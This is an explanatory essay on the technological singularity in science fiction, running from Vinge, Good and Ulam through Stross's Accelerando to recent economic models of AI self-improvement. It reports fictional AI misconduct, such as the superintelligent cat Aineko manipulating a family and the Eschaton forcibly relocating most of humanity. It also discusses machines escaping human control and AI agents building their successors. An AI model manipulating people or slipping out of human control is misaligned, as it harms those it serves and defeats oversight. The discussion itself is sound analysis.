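# The technological singularity in science fiction and the problem of understanding rapid change

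## What the technological singularity is and why it troubled science fiction writers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes faster than people can predict or understand. Most versions link it to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in almost every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its current name in the early 1980s. He described it in a 1983 magazine column and at greater length in a 1993 conference paper. Science fiction writers helped develop the idea from early on, but it also made their work harder. Much of the genre imagines the future by reasoning forward from present technology, which doesn't work for a period nobody can predict.

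The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. According to the online SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, a mathematical singularity is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results. Theory predicts one at the center of a black hole, where gravity would crush matter into an infinitesimal volume. Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. He did not claim that technological progress would become infinitely fast. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) noted that some regular property fails at a mathematical singularity, but nothing need become infinite.

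### Three meanings of the word

People use "singularity" for at least three claims: that change accelerates, that prediction has a limit, and that intelligence can grow explosively. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

A story by Marc Stiegler, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes from a 1989 issue of *Analog*, describes the singularity as technology changing so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms us. Such accelerating change doesn't require a machine that thinks, since steady doubling would be enough. If computers double in power every two years, they become about 33,000 times more powerful in thirty years, and someone who trained at the start may well be unable to keep up by the end. But the curve has no break in it. The doubling time is constant, so a forecaster who knows it can calculate how powerful computers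 will be in any later year.

A limit on prediction is a point beyond which nobody can say what the world will be like. In a 1983 column, Vinge compared the singularity to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Such a limit always depends on what particular forecasters know at a given date, and it can exist without intelligent machines or rapid technological change. The SF Encyclopedia reports that some people therefore think a version of the singularity has already happened, since earlier cultures could not have foreseen a life lived through the internet and mobile phones.

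The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, which then design their own successors even faster. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Any number of generations would then take less than four years in total. With steady doubling every two years, by contrast, thirty years contain only fifteen doublings. The halving of design time is an assumption, and real machines would reach physical limits long before the end of the series. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals may lengthen and the feedback loop may die down.

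Vinge joined the three into one causal account, in which an intelligence explosion makes progress accelerate and puts the result beyond human prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, and that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the usual definitions contradict one another more than they support one another. His example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extends present technological trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and gives dates for what follows. If he can do that, the singularity doesn't limit prediction, at least for those trends. The point seems right, and it matters for fiction because a novelist can use ordinary techniques to depict a world that is merely changing very fast.

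### From Ulam's obituary to Vinge's essay

The oldest passage that histories of the term usually cite is a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on computing and invented much of game theory. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", a point past which life in its familiar form would have to end.

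In his 1993 essay, Vinge treats Ulam's sentence about the singularity as a paraphrase of von Neumann, and adds that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". But Ulam does not specify which of them introduced the word, and he does not date the conversation. He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, about the worry that humanity might lose its interest in science, but uses none in the sentence about the singularity. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer of December 30, 1957, Ulam (1957) described the draft as hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time to make changes. The common claim that von Neumann coined the term therefore rests on one recollection that does not quote him directly.

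A page later Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, but it cannot extend the function to a singular point. Ulam does not connect this remark with the earlier one about a singularity, but a mathematician would have understood that the word implied a limit to extrapolation.

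The two men were describing accelerating change and the limit it would place on prediction. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good added that it was curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and that it was sometimes worthwhile to take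 science fiction seriously. Vinge left out that remark when he quoted the passage in 1993.

The first steps of Good's argument are nearly true by definition, since anything that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is a larger step. It requires each machine to improve on its predecessor by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the series going, and no definition can guarantee that. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

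Vinge instead complained that Good had captured the runaway but failed to follow up its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had realized that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites no printed record of the panel. Its earliest citation is a column of about 900 words from January 1983 in *Omni*, a popular science and science fiction magazine. Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He also said in 2001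 that almost all his science fiction had been dealing with the subject, including the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters reach an Earth from which humanity has vanished.

The essay of 1993, which Vinge presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, is the fullest statement. Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

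- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- the interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biologists improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which the first three routes depend on directly. In a later annotation, he added that the fourth depends on it indirectly. He expected the event within thirty years and, to fix the deadline, wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

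He argues by analogy that change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can imagine what would happen instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would create a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The analogy makes a large change in the pace of invention believable, since one has already occurred, but it doesn't show how large the next one would be.

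It also leaves open how long the transition would last. In the 2005 slides, Vinge described a soft takeoff as taking years and said people may dispute exactly when it began and ended; he listed Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) as an example. A hard takeoff is over in perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, as in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), where the agent of change is biological. Vinge saw grounds for hope in a soft takeoff, but he compared a hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

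Two of the four routes involve raising human intelligence through technology, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing. He judged that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He had hoped to show that this approach was also safer but admitted that he could not. Humans have evolved to be competitive over millions of years, and a newly designed machine might turn out to be more benign.

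Vinge never treated the singularity as certain. In his 1993 essay, he imagined hardware progress levelling off because people could not automate the design work it depends on, leaving the world with very powerful computers that never wake up. In his 2005 slides, he turned the worry into a mock law: the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H, so that E = c log H, where c is a constant. If H doubles every two years, log H rises by a fixed amount in each two-year period, and so does E. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear gains in what computers can do, and there would be no runaway growth. Vinge still concluded that the singularity was the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

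### The barrier in front of the writer

Vinge thought science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete effects of all this. He meant mainly the writers of "hard" science fiction, who keep to known science and try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. He had already written in his 1983 column that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

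Ten years later Vinge described an "opaque wall across the future". Writers could once place unimaginable beings millions of years away, and he cites Olaf Stapledon, whose *Star Maker* (1937) surveys the history of the cosmos. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, but altered beyond what we would recognise as human. By 1993 Vinge thought even interplanetary empires belonged to them. In an interview with the online magazine Strange Horizons, he said he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet gone through a singularity. He called portraying one realistically a significant problem of modern space opera, the branch of the genre about starships and empires. A society able to travel between stars would presumably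 have been able to build superhuman minds for some time already.

His second complaint, which is easy to confuse with the wall, was that accelerating change makes a writer's inventions go stale. He told Salon (1999) that when he started out in the early 1960s, it was easy to have ideas that did not come true for twenty or thirty years. In the 1993 essay, he put the lead time by then at more like eighteen months, though he conceded that he might be losing his imagination with age. A writer can respond to accelerating change by working faster or inventing more boldly, but neither helps against the wall.

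The argument for the wall is roughly that realistic stories set in the future depend on the author working out what people would do with new technology, but after a singularity, minds greater than any human's would make the decisions that shape the world. A human author could not work out what such minds would decide, or why, and so could not know what their world would be like. Intelligence amplification does not solve the problem, because even if the superior minds began as people, the author and the reader would still have ordinary human intelligence.

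Vinge called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A human author trying to imagine a strongly superhuman mind is in the dog's position. Most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak form, but Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

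The argument assumes that the greater minds control whatever the story is about, which is open to doubt even if no author can portray such a mind (writers disagree about that). If these minds leave, or take no interest in people, much of the human world could go on in ways an author can follow. Vinge's own essay also offers some guesses about what lies beyond his wall. He suggests that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. Such general features are enough for an essay, but a story also needs particular events, with causes and motives, and the author has no basis for working those out.

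Vinge ran into the problem at the start of his career, long before he had a name for it. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in March 1966 in *Analog*, then edited by John W. Campbell. The hero is a chimpanzee who gains human intelligence through a link to a computer, as the first subject of an experiment in intelligence amplification. Vinge proposed the natural sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, but Campbell refused. As Vinge later told it, Campbell's letter began by apologizing and saying that Vinge could not write this story, and neither could anyone else. Author and reader already know what human intelligence is like, but neither has experienced the greater intelligence an amplified human would have. Campbell is unlikely to have disliked the theme, since his own 1932 story "The Last Evolution" already contained the idea of a singularity in outline.

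Science fiction writers face this problem whether or not the singularity is real. In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said that some of their readers think it very likely, and that writers will lose those readers if they present a future as realistic but leave the singularity out. Even an author who thinks the idea is mistaken therefore has to explain its absence. This claim is weaker than the one about the wall and much easier to defend, because it depends only on what readers believe.

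Charles Stross, a British writer who had worked as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the 1990s internet boom, chose to depict the whole transition. The title of his book *Accelerando* is the musical instruction to speed up. Its nine linked stories, which *Asimov's Science Fiction* published between 2001 and 2004, follow three generations of one family in three parts of three stories each.

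The first part, "Slow Takeoff", follows Manfred Macx, who gives away profitable ideas in early twenty-first-century Europe. He goes through a ruinous marriage to Pamela and campaigns for legal rights for uploads (minds copied into software), starting with some uploaded lobsters. In "Point of Inflexion", their daughter Amber escapes her mother by going to work near Jupiter, where she founds a small state. She sends an uploaded copy of herself, with sixty-two companions, to an alien communications router three light years away in a ship the size of a drinks can. Beyond the router, the travellers find a vast computer whose builders have disappeared, and they narrowly escape the sentient corporations and scavengers that remain there. In "Singularity", they come home to a solar system whose posthuman inhabitants, the "Vile Offspring", are taking the planets apart to make computers. Ordinary humans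 cannot compete in the Offspring's economy, so the family, now including Amber's son Sirhan, lives among the growing human population at Saturn. Some of the humans finally leave for the stars, where Manfred receives a last offer from Aineko, a robot cat that began as his pet and has grown into a superintelligence that manipulates the family.

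## What drives runaway change in the stories

In I. J. Good's feedback loop, machines design better machines. Fiction writers have tried other drivers, including living cells, an economy and a gift from strangers. In each case, the author has to decide what feeds the loop, what it produces and what slows it down. Those decisions settle much of the plot because they determine how long the change takes, who could stop it, and whether people take part or are replaced.

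### Cells that redesign themselves

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in *Analog* in 1983, and Bear expanded it into a novel in 1985. Its scientist, Vergil Ulam, works for a biotechnology company, where he turns some of his own white blood cells into microscopic computers that can learn and rewrite their own DNA. When his employers order him to destroy the cells, he injects them into his body to save them.

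The cells live on whatever Vergil's bloodstream supplies, and each generation hands on what it has learned, so the population understands its surroundings better and can redesign both itself and Vergil more thoroughly. At first this looks like good health. The cells correct his eyesight, then start rebuilding his skeleton. A cell can test a new design by growing it, so the loop needs no engineers, factories or money.

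At first, the change is limited because Vergil's body contains only so much living matter and the cells know nothing of the world outside him. They lack even our idea of space and think of distance in terms of chemical concentrations. But they learn, and they can pass from one body to another. Vergil's friend Edward, a doctor, eventually electrocutes him in the bath, but by then Edward is carrying the cells himself. In the novel, the cells go on to transform most of North America.

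Because the cells are so small and quick, only a handful of people could have stopped the change, and they had little time. Governments play no real part in the short story because the change is out of control before they could hear of it. Nobody competes with the cells or chooses to join them. The cells use people as raw material, but in the novel they preserve the minds of those they absorb, so Bear is not describing a simple extermination.

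### Computing power and Economics 2.0

In Stross's *Accelerando*, the runaway growth is in computing power. Early in the book, he divides the solar system's processing power by its mass and sets the threshold for the singularity at a million instructions per second per gram. More computing power can run more minds and software agents, whose trade and inventions lead to the conversion of still more matter into processors. By the middle of the book, machines have taken Mercury apart and are preparing to do the same to Venus. In a news bulletin, Stross puts the population at about ten billion, with eight in ten people part of the change and a billion software agents for every living human.

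The supply of matter is slow to limit this loop. The shells of processors around the sun can already support a billion civilisations as complex as the one that existed before the planets were dismantled, when they hold barely a thousandth of the planets' mass. The speed of light is a tighter limit. A signal from the sun takes about 43 minutes to reach Jupiter, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as about eighty years. Advanced civilisations in the novel therefore crowd around their stars, where bandwidth is high and delays are short, until competition for resources produces something that makes them obsolete.

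Economics 2.0, the posthumans' system of exchange, drives the change in the solar system. It replaces ordinary money, which reduces everything people want to a single number, with dealings between elaborate software models of what each participant wants and values. It allocates resources more efficiently than any human arrangement, but people cannot trade in it without changing their minds so deeply that they are no longer recognisably human.

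The humans of *Accelerando* thus lose their place without anyone attacking them. On the online forum LessWrong, Stross wrote that human-style sentience cannot really survive the future he had described, and that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter. No single person started the economic change, as Vergil did with his syringe, so nobody could have called it off. But the change takes decades, so the characters have time to argue, campaign and emigrate.

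Their escape depends on the posthumans' reluctance to leave home, which a reader in the discussion that Stross joined found hard to believe. The reader argued that even a trader who cares only about the next instant could profit from a distant star through a chain of contracts, each taking its value from the next. This is a good objection, because if competition is as fierce as the novel requires, somebody should have found that trade.

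### People with amplified minds

Vinge's own fiction often makes a person part of the feedback loop. In his novella "True Names" (1981), two hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, connect their minds to the world's computer network and experience it as a fantasy landscape. To defeat an opponent called the Mailman, they take over processors around the world. Each processor lets them perceive and control more at once, which makes the next one easier to take, and they briefly become superhuman.

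In *True Names*, the hackers' power is limited because the network has a finite amount of hardware, the Mailman competes for it, and the authorities can disconnect parts of it. The most important limit is that the hackers remain people with their own reasons for stopping, and they give the power back once they have won. *Blood Music* could not end this way, because Vergil cannot recall his cells as a hacker can release a borrowed processor. The Mailman turns out to be a forgotten government security program that had been growing by itself. *True Names* therefore set intelligence amplification against a separately built machine mind twelve years before Vinge's essay on the singularity.

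Keeping the episode brief also avoids Campbell's objection that nobody could write about an amplified human, because Vinge has to describe superhuman experience for only a few pages, from the point of view of someone gaining or losing those abilities. In *Marooned in Realtime* the same loop runs for decades. The characters left their own time in different years, and those who left later have far more powerful equipment and closer links to it. None of them stayed to the end, so Vinge can show several stages of the change without showing its final stage.

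### Technology as a gift

Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) contains two singularities. The earlier one produced the Eschaton, a superintelligence that instantly removed nine-tenths of Earth's population, scattered them over distant planets and forbade anyone to interfere with its past. Paul Lucas remarks in his Strange Horizons review that this singularity happened so fast that humanity knew nothing about it until the Eschaton announced itself.

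The other is the main plot. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploads, arrives at a backward colony of the New Republic, whose rulers restrict most people to nineteenth-century technology. It drops telephones from orbit and offers anything in return for information it does not have. Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, trades a political tract for a cornucopia machine, which can build any object it has a pattern for. Lucas notes that the old order breaks down within days.

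In this loop, the colony supplies novelty, in the form of stories and ideas, and receives the means to satisfy almost any material want. The colony invents very little. It jumps to a level of technology that others reached long ago, and such a jump ends when the recipients catch up with the givers or the givers leave. Until then, people are limited mainly by what they think to ask for. The colony's governor, for example, wishes to be a boy again and have adventures, and comes to regret it.

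Rubenstein is disappointed too. He had expected the machines to bring about his revolution, but people who can make everything they need have little use for any government, including his. The New Republic sends a battle fleet, which the Festival's self-replicating machines consume. When the Festival moves on, colonists who miss the old life settle under the surviving imperial officers. Such a return is impossible in *Accelerando*, where the economy itself drives the change.

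In Strange Horizons, Lucas objects that the fleet had some warning and should have found a defence, for instance by electrifying the hulls. He grants that the machines may be much hardier than bacteria but says they are still basically microbes. He also argues that gravity control and faster-than-light travel ought to change society about as much as nanotechnology, yet Stross mentions them in passing and spends pages on the machines. This second complaint applies to most fiction of this kind, because an author who wants readers to follow one runaway technology usually has to hold the others constant.

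Whether people take part depends largely on what the loop needs from them. Vinge's hackers are a working part of their loop. The Festival needs people for new information, so it bargains with them, however carelessly. Economics 2.0 needs humans only to get started, and Bear's cells need them mainly as hosts.

### Do minds improve themselves?

All of these loops except the Festival's gifts depend on the idea that a more capable mind is better at improving itself. Several science fiction writers doubt this. In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021), Ted Chiang pointed out that very intelligent people have not found a way to make themselves more intelligent, so we have no example of the process that Good took for granted.

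Chiang's best illustration is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. A slow compiler can produce very fast programs. If a programmer uses such a compiler to compile its own source code, the new copy runs faster than the old one. But it produces the same output, so compiling it again brings no further improvement.

Chiang argued that when recursive improvement does happen, it happens in civilisation as a whole, as people invent tools for thinking and pass them on. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, also reports Chiang's remark that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it against us. On that view, it makes more sense to worry about Economics 2.0 than about a machine that rewrites itself.

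One reply, *Until Its Time Comes*, accepts most of this, including the point about civilisation, but adds that there may be more than one route to the same result. Chiang's own account suggests what another might be. If progress comes from many minds sharing tools, a company that runs thousands of AI agents alongside its researchers meets that condition, and no single program has to understand or rewrite itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote all the code, then took short snippets from chatbots, and later had agents write entire files. People and the previous models together build each new model. This answers Chiang on whether improvement can feed on itself, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong, and civilisation took a very long time to improve itself.

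Stross had given different reasons ten years earlier. He wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011) because readers of *Accelerando* kept taking him for a believer. He admitted that he could not prove a hard takeoff impossible. His main argument was that people want machines to do human tasks, but have little reason to build one with moods, laziness or motives of its own. A helpful AI would treat its owner's needs as its own, and he thought it no more likely to bootstrap itself to a higher intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off. He also expected religious opposition to uploading, and thought an uploaded mind would need a convincing simulated body.

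The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity* that most thoughtful believers would agree about much of this. Designers probably would make AI solicitous where they could. That says little about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how fast the economy would then grow. (Stross has since also called the whole idea a reworked Christianity, which is a claim about the believers and leaves Hanson's questions where they were.)

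Another difficulty for Stross is that an obedient machine can take part in the loop if its owner asks it to work on AI. Researchers at AI companies now ask for this. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The agents can take part without wanting to become cleverer, as long as the researchers want better models.

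Greg Egan, an Australian writer of hard science fiction, questions whether any intelligence could be very far above ours. An old home computer can in principle do any calculation that a new one can, given enough time and storage, and Egan suspects that minds are similar. Ancient aliens might think faster and know more than we do, but anyone capable of abstract reasoning has the same basic tools and could understand the aliens with enough patience and paper. According to io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, he also thinks that AI may be further off than people expect, and that this may not be a bad thing.

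Egan's argument relies on what a mind can do "in principle", which can include carrying out steps without understanding them. A well-trained chimpanzee with unlimited time and paper could work through a program that simulates a human brain and understand none of it. Even if Egan is right that no mind is better in kind, a million copies of a good researcher, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, could outpace human science. His argument therefore weakens Vinge's idea of an opaque wall more than it weakens the idea of an intelligence explosion.

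In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the novelist Ramez Naam and the journalist George Dvorsky agree that machines could surpass people, but Naam argues that a machine twice as smart as a human would not necessarily be able to become infinitely smart. For many problems, exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress. If every extra stop on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best order, doubling the computer's speed allows only one more stop. Vinge's mock law about software described a similar pattern. Dvorsky replies that infinite intelligence isn't necessary, since a large number of narrow systems that outdo people in many fields could transform the world fairly quickly.

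### Measuring the loop

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis rest on growth assumptions without adequate support. Since then, economists have begun to quantify the feedback loop in AI research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. How efficiency grows depends on how much a 1% rise increases the speed at which researchers make further gains, when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. If that speed rises by less than 1%, growth slows. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, with a steady doubling time. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate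 keeps rising, which the economists call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Existing efficiency affects new research along two paths. It can make further ideas easier or harder to find, an effect they measure by a number *a*. It also makes AI systems more capable, by an amount *c*, and more capable systems speed up research, by an amount *b*. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

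Because *b* and *c* multiply, a low value of either weakens the whole loop. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. As Cunningham and colleagues note, this means Good cannot say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The economists estimate the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.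 The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

That conclusion is tentative, and the economists describe their calibration as very rough. They believe the return per point is increasing, in which case an average over the whole period understates its current value. In one test they cite, Anthropic compared AI and human choices about how to proceed in research. The 2025 models won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. But the 15% threshold assumes that efficiency and research effort have been growing equally fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than efficiency, each unit of effort produces less, and the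 true threshold is higher. In a note from METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of easy problems could also break the loop. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots helping with an apple harvest, starting from the common observation that the agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some evidence of this. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already well-optimised program and up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions.

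Agents may also speed up one part of the work and leave another unchanged. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think AI could improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics or making code run faster, while progress in messier fields stays slow.

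Their paper also describes a loop much like the one in *Accelerando*, in which better AI earns money, the money buys more chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. If this loop is strong enough, it can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. It is already running inside AI companies, though investors who expect future returns currently fund much of the spending. Power, capital or the size of the economy could eventually limit it. Local opposition could too, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

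*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how growth will proceed, since energy, hardware, experiments and human decisions can all restrain it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the balance between feedback and restraints as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. The number can fall again as research gets harder, and it does not depend on AI reaching any particular level of ability. It could therefore pass 1 in an AI industry before anybody saw progress speed up, and progress could also be very fast for other reasons while the number stayed below 1.

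## Why characters cannot agree whether the singularity has begun

People living through a runaway change may not know that it has started, and those who think it has may not agree on the date. In chapter 5 of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the uploaded passengers of the tiny starship *Field Circus* have this argument five hours before they reach an alien router. They are drinking in a simulated Amsterdam café when a journalist called Donna asks whether they believe in the singularity and when it took place.

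Pierre says the singularity happened four years ago, when the ship's computers began to run their minds. Su Ang dates it to the 2010s, when Manfred freed the uploaded lobsters. Boris says it hasn't happened yet. Pierre then suggests another date, eleven in the morning on June 6, 1969, when the first packets of data passed between two machines on the network that became the internet. Boris loses patience and calls the whole idea a Christian rapture for atheist nerds, repeating Pierre's earlier joke.

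### What each answer takes for granted

In his first answer, Pierre treats the singularity as a change in what people are. These characters became software four years earlier, but most of their originals are still alive at home and did not change that day. By this definition, the singularity happens on different dates for different people, and for some it never happens.

Su Ang dates the singularity to the arrival of a new kind of mind. Vinge's view is similar, except that he required the new mind to be superhuman, and the lobsters needed a human to negotiate their freedom. When Boris calls the idea rubbish, she reminds him that technicians moved everyone's minds out of their heads while they were awake, and that they all now live in a computer the size of a fingertip, three light years from home. She asks how he can call such a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. Boris retreats,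 saying he meant the singularity and not the uploading, so they agree on every fact and disagree only about what to call a singularity.

When Pierre dates the singularity to 1969, he switches to defining it as a limit on prediction. He says nobody before the first network connection could have foreseen the world that came after it, but the same is true of printing or fire. The exact date he gives is also wrong, since the first message on that network went out on October 29. Stross may have intended the mistake, because Su Ang has just sent Pierre a private warning not to play games with the journalist.

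Boris has the strictest definition. He requires a moment when the rate of change is infinite, after which nobody from before can predict anything. His is the only answer that defines the singularity as a single instant, but that instant can never come because no physical process reaches an infinite rate. Vinge avoided this problem by saying that nothing need become infinite.

Just before this scene, readers see a bulletin from the solar system dated to the last million seconds, or about twelve days, before "the discontinuity". By the book's chronology, Boris is right, though only by days. The passengers couldn't know this, because only the barest summary of the news reaches the ship, and light takes almost three years to cross the distance. Even the news that does arrive is hard to use. When the cat tells Pierre about a revolution in "switched entanglement routers", he replies that it almost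 sounds as if it makes sense.

Later in the chapter, Su Ang worries that they don't know enough about civilisations that have been through a singularity. Amber snaps that it isn't a singularity but a brief burst of acceleration, which she compares to cosmological inflation, the extremely rapid expansion of the early universe. This fifth answer assumes a different shape of growth from Boris's.

### Growth curves and their missing starting points

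Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval. If computing power doubles each year, then at any date it is about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten years later. The bend in a graph of such growth, which people often point to as the moment when growth took off, depends on where the graph stops. If someone extends the graph by ten years and rescales it to fit the page, the bend appears ten years later.

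Exponential growth has no turning point for anyone to notice, and it needn't feel dramatic. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially without the owner ever experiencing a wealth explosion.

Boris's infinity requires stronger feedback. Suppose that the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the level *x*, so that

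d*x*/d*t* = *k x*².

Dividing by *x*² and integrating from a starting level *x*₀ gives 1/*x* = 1/*x*₀ − *kt*, or

*x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *k x*₀ *t*).

This is hyperbolic growth. The bottom of the fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*k x*₀), when *x* becomes infinite. If *k x*₀ is 0.02 a year, growth starts at 2% a year and *x* becomes infinite at year 50. The table compares this curve with a continuously compounded exponential that starts at the same level and growth rate.

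| Year | Hyperbolic level | Hyperbolic growth rate per year | Exponential level at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.5% | 1.22 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.65 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.12 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.40 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.66 |

Halfway to the date when a hyperbola becomes infinite, its level has only doubled, and three-quarters of the way there it has only quadrupled. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the machine generations whose design time halves. After ten years, the two curves differ by about 2%, which measurement errors could easily hide. The hyperbola therefore has no noticeable beginning, even though it ends at an exact date. Someone who waits until the growth rate has quadrupled before believing in it has only a quarter of the time left.

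A forecaster can distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth by checking whether the doubling time is shrinking. They can also plot 1/*x*, where *x* is the growing quantity. Under hyperbolic growth, 1/*x* falls in a straight line, and the date when the line would reach zero is the date when *x* would become infinite. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow within about ten years, which shows that a curve can fit past data well even if the feedback driving the growth doesn't last.

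Amber's brief burst corresponds to an S-shaped curve. The simplest version is logistic growth,

d*x*/d*t* = *r x* (1 − *x*/*K*),

where *K* is a ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below it. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still nine-tenths of *r*, so the curve looks much like an exponential. The level rises fastest at half the ceiling and more slowly after that. This curve does have a turning point, which mathematicians call a point of inflexion, and "Point of Inflexion" is Stross's title for the middle part of the book. One of his bulletins welcomes readers to "the moment of maximum change", and the next to the downslope. Only a narrator with hindsight can write such headlines. People at the inflexion point would see the fastest change in history, and would have to wait for it to slow before they could say that the peak had passed.

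### Failures of recognition

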